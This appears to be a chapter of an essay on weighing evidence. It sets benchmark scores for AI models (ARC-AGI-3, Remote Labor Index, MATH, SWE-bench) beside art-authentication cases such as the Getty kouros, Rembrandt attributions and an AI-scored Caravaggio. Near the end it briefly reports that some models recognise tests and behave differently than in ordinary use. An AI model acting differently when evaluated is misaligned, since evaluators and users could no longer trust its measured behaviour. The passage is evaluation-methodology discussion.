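OpenAI gave some of the missing information in October 2026, when it released solutions to 377 open questions from nearly every branch of mathematics. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the model had tried roughly 4,000 problems and failed on the vast majority. If all the solutions came from that list, it solved about 9%. That is a very high rate for problems mathematicians had left open, but nobody could have calculated it without knowing how many problems the model had tried.

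About half of the solutions had Lean proofs when OpenAI released them, and checking had found no mistakes by the model. The model often failed, but its announced solutions were dependable. Most also needed little computing. The average solution took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, whereas OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem a month earlier had used 10,000 agents and millions of dollars of computing. A record of help should include the computing used, because a customer with an ordinary subscription can't repeat a demonstration that needed 10,000 agents.

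All these successes are in mathematics, where an automatic checker can reward correct work during training as well as test it afterwards. Skill learned that way may not extend to work that nobody can check automatically. Models released earlier in 2026 could still get a simple question wrong when it was worded like a familiar riddle.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small interactive games in which the player has to work out how each game behaves by trying actions. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report written before the benchmark's release, describes plans to include hundreds of previously unseen environments and to compare how many actions people and AI systems need.

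*ARC-AGI-3* introduced the benchmark in March 2026, when people could solve every environment and leading models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these results in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, from the same month, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. Which model looks better at learning new games therefore depends on the setup.

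An experiment on a preview of the benchmark shows how much the software around a model could contribute. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program that had no training. It kept a map of the game states it had reached and the actions that led from one to another, and used the map to decide what to try next. It solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels and came third on the private leaderboard, well ahead of agents that relied on leading language models.

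Patient searching was therefore enough to finish many levels of the preview. Counting actions helps expose such searching, because a player who understands a game shouldn't need to try nearly everything. The result also suggests checking Astra's 100% by running a weaker model in the same adapted setup. If the weaker model improves nearly as much as Astra did, the setup is probably responsible for much of Astra's improvement. By Harding and Sharadin's definition, success under one set of conditions still counts as a capability, but anyone who reports it should state the conditions.

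A model that succeeds in environments it has never seen is unlikely to have memorised the answers, but it may have practised on similar environments. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that as developers collected training data aimed at earlier versions of the test, models came to fit even those versions' carefully built question sets too closely. A developer could likewise build hundreds of similar games and train a model on them. The model would then learn something real about exploring small games, but it might improve much less at other tasks, such as finding its way round an unfamiliar accounting program.

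### Paid projects and research tasks

The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), when the best agent scored 2.5%. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, which gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

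These projects are closer to most jobs than an open problem in topology is, but the results are harder to check. Somebody has to judge whether each project is as good as a professional's, and raters can favour polish. That preference is unlikely to explain a rise from 2.5% to 41.3%, though, since professionals' work is usually polished too. Fable 5.2 still fell short on almost three projects in five, so an employer who can't tell good work from bad would have trouble using it without supervision.

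OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October, agents working inside the company completed 46% of a group of research tasks without help, up from 23% in March. Researchers had given the agents these tasks, each of which would take a person two to four hours. Success rates by type of work ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

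An average hides this. Suppose one team's tasks are nine-tenths monitoring and one-tenth serving code, and another team has the opposite mix. With the same agents, they can expect success rates of

- 0.9 × 79% + 0.1 × 25% = 74% for the first team
- 0.1 × 79% + 0.9 × 25% = 30% for the second

The figures also depend on what researchers choose to delegate. The success rate will understate the improvement if researchers hand over harder tasks as they come to trust the agents, and overstate it if they stop delegating the kinds of tasks the agents fail at. Giving the agents the same sample of tasks every month would avoid both problems, as long as the tasks stayed out of the training data.

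### Do secret questions last longer?

A held-out test keeps its questions from developers, so the questions are new to each model. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026), a study of 60 benchmarks, found little support for the common belief that such private benchmarks stay useful longer than public ones.

They call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer reliably tell the best models apart and their scores are close to the highest that anyone has reached. To measure this, they take the best score s₁ and the fifth-best score s₅ and calculate

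R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, saturation index = e^(−R²)

where SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. An index near 1 means that the gap is small compared with chance variation. By this measure, nearly half of the benchmarks were saturated. Older ones were more likely to be, while keeping the test questions private made little difference.

The index depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues count questions. In calculating the standard error, they treat a benchmark of n questions as if it had only √n, so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the results. If the best model scores 90% on a 1,000-question test and the fifth-best scores 88%, the index is 0.94 when the test is counted as about 32 questions, which they class as very high saturation, but 0.13 when all 1,000 are counted, which they class as low. When they tried using the full number of questions, only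 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same class, although the ranking of benchmarks changed much less. The "nearly half" figure is therefore rough, and less firm than the finding that older benchmarks are more saturated.

The comparison of private with public benchmarks is also weak because only four of the 60 were private. If two of those four had saturated, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. The study gives no good reason to expect private benchmarks to last longer, but it can't show that they saturate equally fast.

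It would not be surprising if models also reached high scores on private tests. Keeping a test secret prevents models from memorising its answers, but it doesn't prevent them from getting better at the task or stop developers from practising on similar questions. If every leading model scores 95% on a private test, the test is no longer much use for choosing between them, but the scores are good evidence that all of them can answer questions of that kind. The same scores on a public test might come partly from leaked answers.

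## Weighing the evidence

A high score on a public test is still some evidence of skill, even if leaked answers might explain part of it. Most findings about paintings and AI systems are like this. Each fits more than one explanation, and the examiner has to decide how strongly several of them together support a claim. Probability theory has a rule for this, which goes back to the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes:

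posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × …

The prior odds are the odds that the claim is true before the examiner considers the findings, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. Each finding contributes a likelihood ratio, or LR:

LR = P(finding if the claim is true) / P(finding if the claim is false)

A finding with a ratio of 1 is equally likely either way, so it doesn't change the odds.

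### A doubtful painting and a high score

People send the Kallir Research Institute more than a hundred supposed works by the Austrian painter Egon Schiele every year. About 95% are fakes, forgeries or misattributions, according to the institute's president, Jane Kallir (2026), in *In the age of AI, can art expertise be digitised?* A new submission therefore starts with odds of about 5 to 95, or 1 to 19, of being genuine. Suppose an examiner makes three findings about such a picture, one after another. The percentages for each finding are invented:

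| Finding | If genuine | If not | LR | Odds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The canvas is old enough | 98% | 49% | 2 | 2 to 19 (10%) |
| A letter in a museum archive describes the picture | 40% | 2% | 20 | 40 to 19 (68%) |
| The paint contains a pigment first sold after the artist's death | 0.1% | 20% | 1/200 | 0.2 to 19 (1%) |

The old canvas is only weak evidence that the painting is authentic, because many forgers use one. The letter is strong evidence of authenticity, provided nobody planted it as Drewe did. The late pigment is evidence of forgery, and it outweighs both.

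Sloggett explains in *Unmasking Art Forgery* that finding the right pigments can't establish who painted a picture, because thousands of pictures contain the same ones, but one modern material may be enough to rule an artist out. Restoration is the main exception. If chemists would find the late pigment in 10% of genuine pictures with this much restoration, the third ratio is only 10% / 20% = 1/2, and the odds end at 20 to 19.

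The same rule applies to a benchmark. Suppose an examiner starts with even odds that a model can solve at least 85% of new questions of a certain kind, and the model scores 90% on a public benchmark. If the claim is true, the probability of a score this high is 90%. If it is false, the probability is still 30%, because the model may have seen the answers or found a shortcut. The ratio is 3, so the odds rise to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

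The examiner then tries a variant test, and the score hardly drops. Suppose this would happen 80% of the time if the claim were true and 10% of the time if it were false. The result multiplies the odds by 8, bringing them to 24 to 1, or a probability of 96%. The variant test is stronger evidence than the original score because a model without the skill would probably have failed it.

### Tests that share a weakness

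Suppose the examiner skips the variants and uses a second public benchmark, which also has a ratio of 3 by itself. Multiplying gives 9 to 1, or 90%. But if both benchmarks are on the same website, a model that passed the first because of leaked answers has probably seen the second as well. The correct ratio for the second test takes the first result into account:

LR₂ = P(passes second if it has the skill and passed first) / P(passes second if it lacks the skill and passed first)

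If both probabilities are 90%, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 3 to 1. An examiner who ran twelve benchmarks from that website and multiplied the ratios would get odds of 531,441 to 1 (3¹²) from what amounts to one piece of evidence.

The first investigation of the Courtauld *Procuress* had this problem. Van Meegeren took care over both the canvas and the pigments, and a forger careful enough to pass a test of one was likely to pass a test of the other.

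### The Getty kouros

A kouros is a marble statue of a standing nude youth, a type Greek sculptors carved in the seventh and sixth centuries BC. One arrived in seven pieces at the J. Paul Getty Museum in Malibu in September 1983, and the museum bought it in 1985. In 1992 the museum sent it to Athens, where specialists debated whether it was ancient. Their papers appear in *The Getty Kouros Colloquium* (J. Paul Getty Museum and Museum of Cycladic Art, 1993).

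The style worried many experts. Marion True of the Getty compared the hair with statues from around 600 BC, the hands with one from about 575 to 550, and the feet with examples from about 550 to 525. A forger who copied parts of different statues might well produce such a mixture. But the archaeologist Brunilde Ridgway replied that excavators had found genuine statues with equally odd combinations.

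Ridgway also objected that when a detail matched a known kouros, people said the forger had copied it, and when it matched nothing, they said the forger didn't know any better. If either result counts against the statue, the other must count in its favour. For example, if a forger is more likely than an ancient sculptor to carve a detail with a known parallel, the forger must be less likely to carve one without a parallel, because the two probabilities add up to 100% for each of them.

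For a while, the surface of the stone seemed to show that the work was genuine. The marble is dolomite, which contains magnesium, and early tests found that the outermost layer had lost its magnesium and turned into calcite. Experts believed that this change took a very long time in nature and that nobody could produce it artificially. If they were right, a modern forgery would almost never have such a layer, so the likelihood ratio would be very large.

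The assumption was wrong. By about 1990 researchers had shown that a forger could remove the magnesium, according to Trafficking Culture's *Getty Kouros*. Later analysis found that the layer was mostly a different mineral, calcium oxalate. Lichens growing on marble can produce the acid that forms it, but artists and forgers also use that acid to clean stone. Radiocarbon dating gave the crust an age of several thousand years, but it gave a similar age to crusts the scientists had just made in the laboratory, so the result had a likelihood ratio close to 1.

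Some technical evidence still suggested the statue was genuine. Museum staff tried more than 200 times to imitate the surface crust and never matched its structure. Peter Rockwell, who studied the carving, found marks that probably came from a kind of axe European marble carvers had stopped using in the early sixteenth century. Norbert Baer, another participant, warned that failing to copy the crust doesn't prove that no forger could make it. He was also puzzled that X-ray tests had identified the crust as calcite in the first place.

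The ownership papers were certainly false, since one letter dated 1952 had a postal code that didn't exist until 1972. This discredits the statue's recorded history, but it is weaker evidence about its age, because someone selling a genuine statue from an illegal dig would also need false papers.

In 1990 the scholar Jeffrey Spier told the museum about a small fake torso with shoulders and hands similar to those of its kouros. According to rumours in the art trade, the same sculptor had carved both from one block. The museum bought the torso and set out to prove the kouros a fake. Tests showed that the marble came from different blocks, and only the torso had marks from modern power tools.

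The museum's label for the kouros read "Greece (?) about 530 B.C. or modern forgery". In 2018 the museum left the statue out of its refurbished galleries and put it in storage, according to Looting Matters' *The Getty kouros* (2018). The label fairly summarized the published evidence, since the style and forged papers count against the statue while the carving and complex crust count for it. Nobody has good figures for how often a forger or an ancient sculptor would produce any of these features, so the rule can't turn them into reliable odds.

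### How many Rembrandts?

Rembrandt's paintings are hard to attribute because his pupils learned to paint like him, in his workshop and with his materials. Estimates of how many he painted have varied widely. The National Gallery of Art's *Issues of Attribution in the Rembrandt Workshop* gives 614 paintings in John Smith's 1836 catalogue and more than 700 in the early twentieth century. Horst Gerson accepted only 420 in 1968.

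In 1968 a group of Dutch scholars began the Rembrandt Research Project, hoping science would help them remove later imitations from the list of Rembrandt's works. They dated wooden panels by their tree rings, compared canvas weaves and sampled the ground, the layer beneath the paint. The tests revealed hardly any later imitations. Most of the doubtful pictures could have come from Rembrandt's own workshop, so the scholars couldn't use the materials to tell his work from his pupils'.

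The team went back to judging mainly by eye. In its first three volumes, it put each painting into one of three classes: A for accepted, B for undecided and C for rejected. Its leader, Josua Bruyn, assumed that Rembrandt's style changed between periods but little within them. The Burlington Magazine's *The Rembrandt Research Project and its denouement* (2015) gives an example of the resulting error. Three small pictures on gilded copper may all date from the same time, but the team put two of them in class B because their styles differed. Scholars on the project now attribute all three to Rembrandt.

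Ernst van de Wetering, who had joined as an assistant, took over after the original team broke up in 1993. He looked for separate pieces of evidence that supported the same conclusion even if none was decisive by itself, and compared this to Bayes's theory. *Connoisseurship and Rembrandt's Paintings* (Van de Wetering, 2008) applies the method to a sketch of a man's head in Copenhagen that another scholar had called a mediocre copy of Rembrandt's *Knight with a falcon* in Gothenburg.

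The ground of the sketch contains quartz, which is found on canvas only in pictures from Rembrandt's workshop. The canvas also came from the same roll as the *Knight*. Both findings make a later copy unlikely, but a pupil could have used the same roll and ground. Van de Wetering therefore examined the head itself. It is slightly turned and tilted in the sketch, which changes how the nose, eyes and forehead are drawn. A copyist had no reason to introduce such difficult changes, whereas a painter working from a live model would have had to make them. This is good evidence against a copy. The case for Rembrandt over a pupil is weaker, because it depends partly on the quality of the brushwork, which van de Wetering still had to judge by eye.

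In 2014 Van de Wetering's final survey reinstated 44 paintings that the project's first three volumes had rejected. Those volumes had accepted only 146. One of the reinstated pictures, a *Flight into Egypt* in Tours, had lost its attribution largely because of his own earlier arguments. The reversals show that the project had rejected paintings too confidently, but they don't prove that the new verdicts are right, since nobody has a list of correct attributions to check them against. Van de Wetering didn't claim that his verdicts were final. The art historian Katarzyna Krzyżagorska-Pisarek quotes the project's admission that it could offer "only degrees of probability".

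### What 85.7% means

In September 2025 an AI company offered a very precise figure for another disputed picture. *The Lute Player* exists in three nearly identical versions. Scholars accept the Hermitage version, in St Petersburg, as Caravaggio's. In 1990 Keith Christiansen, a curator at the Metropolitan Museum of Art, declared a second version, from the Wildenstein collection, genuine too. He considered the third, from Badminton House in England, a copy. Sotheby's agreed when it sold the Badminton picture for £71,000 in 2001, according to Hyperallergic's *AI Company Says It Has Outsmarted Caravaggio Experts*.

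The Swiss company Art Recognition reached the opposite conclusion about both disputed versions. Its *Caravaggio’s Lute Player* reports an 85.7% probability that Caravaggio painted the Badminton version. The company's software also classed the Wildenstein version as a likely copy, though with less confidence. Clovis Whitfield, who had bought the Badminton picture with a partner, said the result "knocks Mr Christiansen off his perch", as quoted in The Irish Times' *AI analysis finds €81,000 painting dismissed as copy* (2025). Christiansen disputed both results. Whitfield has a stake in the answer, and Christiansen was defending a judgement he had published.

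Holland's *Masterpiece or cheap copy?* describes how the company trains its software. Its historians collect one set of photographs of an artist's accepted works and a second set showing copies, forgeries, works by followers and AI-generated imitations. Developers cut the photographs into patches and add altered versions with different lighting. The software learns to separate the two sets and then scores a new photograph.

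The score measures how strongly the software associates that photograph with the set labelled "Caravaggio". Navigating.art's *What a confidence score can't tell you* explains that such scores are often badly calibrated, so works scored at 85.7% may be genuine much more or much less often than that. The labels also come from earlier experts, and if those experts wrongly accepted a picture, the software will learn from it, just as scholars learned from the *Emmaus*.

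Even a well-calibrated score depends on the mix of pictures used to check it. A probability of 85.7% means odds of 6 to 1. If half the pictures in that mix were genuine, the starting odds were even, so the score has a likelihood ratio of 6. A picture that starts with odds of 1 to 19, like Kallir's submissions, would reach only 6 to 19, or 24%. The experts disagree about the right starting odds for the Badminton picture, and the software can't supply them.

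Near-identical versions are also an awkward case for this kind of software. Holland reports that the model looks for Caravaggio's shapes, colours and compositions, but a faithful copy has all of these too. Since the software scored the two disputed versions differently, it must have responded to something else. That could be the brushwork, which would be useful evidence, or it could be the varnish, the condition of the paint or the photography. Chief executive Carina Popovici admits that the company doesn't know for sure how its models reach their conclusions. A direct check would be to score several photographs of each version, along with good copies of other Caravaggios that the software had never seen.

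Popovici also says that the software identified every Beltracchi forgery she tested as a fake. That is encouraging, but a program that rejected everything would do equally well, so we need to know how often it rejects genuine works. AI methods can also contradict each other. In 2023 researchers at the University of Bradford used facial recognition to compare a disputed Madonna with one by Raphael and concluded that both were "undoubtedly" by the same artist. Art Recognition's software gave an 85% chance that Raphael did not paint the disputed picture.

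### Rejecting the real thing

Van Gogh painted *Sunset at Montmajour* in 1888. According to NHPR's *How To Love A Fake*, it spent years in a Norwegian attic because people believed it was a forgery, and the Van Gogh Museum in Amsterdam later exhibited it as genuine. Rejecting a real Van Gogh is as much an error as accepting a fake one, but it attracts less suspicion. Van de Wetering quotes the connoisseur Max Friedländer's observation that critics who reject a work tend to look more rigorous than those who accept it. Only about half of Friedländer's own attributions have lasted.

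How much evidence an examiner should demand depends on what each mistake would cost. The examiner should accept a claim when

posterior odds > cost of wrongly accepting it / cost of wrongly rejecting it

A museum that would lose €10 million by buying a fake and €2 million by passing up a genuine picture should buy only if the odds that the picture is genuine are above 5 to 1. An owner about to throw away a supposed fake should keep it even if the odds that it is genuine are quite low. Similarly, a hospital choosing a model for diagnosis should worry most about overrating it, while a government testing whether a model can break into computer networks should worry most about missing that ability.

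Faulty scoring can cause a wrongful rejection without anyone noticing. While studying leaked copies of MATH, Schaeffer and colleagues found an error in the LM Evaluation Harness, software used to run many benchmarks. It marked only about 70% of the benchmark's own reference solutions correct. They worked with its developers to fix the error, and the reference solutions then scored 100%. Some MATH scores obtained with the software before 23 August 2025 may therefore be wrong.

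If the software rejected correct answers at that rate for every model, one that solved 80% of the problems would score 56%. The real effect probably varied between models, because a scorer may accept one way of writing an answer and reject another. Running the answer key through the scorer is an easy way to catch some of these errors, but not all of them. In the SWE-bench Verified audit, the reference repairs passed tests that rejected other correct repairs.

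### Measuring the right quality

A scorer can mark every answer correctly on a benchmark that measures the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* examined how well creators of language-model benchmarks deal with construct validity. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 articles from six leading conferences to 2,189. A language model and then human reviewers removed unsuitable articles, leaving 445 benchmarks for 29 specialists to assess.

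About 78% of the articles defined the quality they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, can mean different things to different people. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the articles used statistical tests or gave margins of error, and just over half offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

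At least 27% of the benchmarks relied partly on questions chosen because they were easy to obtain. This can distort a score even if none of the answers leaked. For example, the AIME mathematics competition doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model could do well on AIME and still make mistakes with larger numbers.

The review left out benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at a conference, and its percentages are approximate. Two reviewers separately assessed a sample of 46 articles, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. But this moderate disagreement is unlikely to explain a figure as low as 16% for statistical testing.

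*Measuring what Matters* makes eight recommendations to benchmark creators. They should define the quality they want to measure, keep other skills from affecting the score, choose representative tasks and explain the limits of any data they reuse. They should prepare for contamination, report uncertainty, study the errors models make and justify the claim that the benchmark measures the quality. As an example, the researchers judge GSM8K generally valid for school mathematics problems. They are less satisfied with its use as a measure of "logical reasoning", because a model may also fail a problem through poor reading or arithmetic.

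Comparing benchmarks provides another check. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that if MATH, FrontierMath and AIME all measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others. The scores should also be less closely related to scores for different skills. A simple statistical model of this treats each score as

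x = λc + e

where c is the capability, λ is how strongly the benchmark depends on it, and e covers everything peculiar to that benchmark, including chance. If several benchmarks agree, statisticians can estimate c from what their scores have in common. But leaked answers may be common to them too. If the developers who trained on MATH's answers also trained on AIME's, the leak will raise both scores together and look like part of c.

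The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, a co-author of the study of practice on benchmark-style questions, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that he considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, and has studied why they have driven progress anyway. One reason may be that a benchmark can support a comparison even when it can't support a broad claim about capability. In 2012 a neural network easily beat other programs on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs. That was good evidence that the new method classified those photographs better than older methods did, whether or not the network recognised objects the way people do.

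### Who checks the checkers

Someone who buys an AI system usually sees a score without the information needed to weigh it. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Whoever publishes a score should say how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated requirements its tests contain and what they did about leaks. The publisher should also give a separate score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest.

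The history of SWE-bench Pro supports this proposal. Five months after recommending it in place of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had engineers examine the public part, concluded that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI didn't publish its verdict on each task, so outsiders can't remove the faulty ones and recalculate old scores.

Companies also advertise results on private benchmarks. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on one called Expert-SWE, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, without describing the benchmark's contents. Publishing the tasks would make them more likely to leak into training data, so a company has a legitimate reason to keep them secret. An outside evaluator could inspect them without making them public.

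Outside evaluation groups, including Apollo Research and the nonprofit METR, have already tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI. How much they can find out depends on what each company lets them see.

Some models can recognise a test and may behave differently in it than in ordinary use. Evaluators with access to a company's internal records of ordinary use could compare the two, which they couldn't do by asking another set of questions.

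A favourable report is stronger evidence if the evaluator could have published an unfavourable one. Berenson's buyers didn't know about his commissions, and visitors to Chatbot Arena didn't see the scores of variants that companies didn't release. Evaluators should therefore state in each report whether the company being evaluated could edit or block it. If the company removes a passage, the evaluator could still state whether the missing text would change the conclusion.
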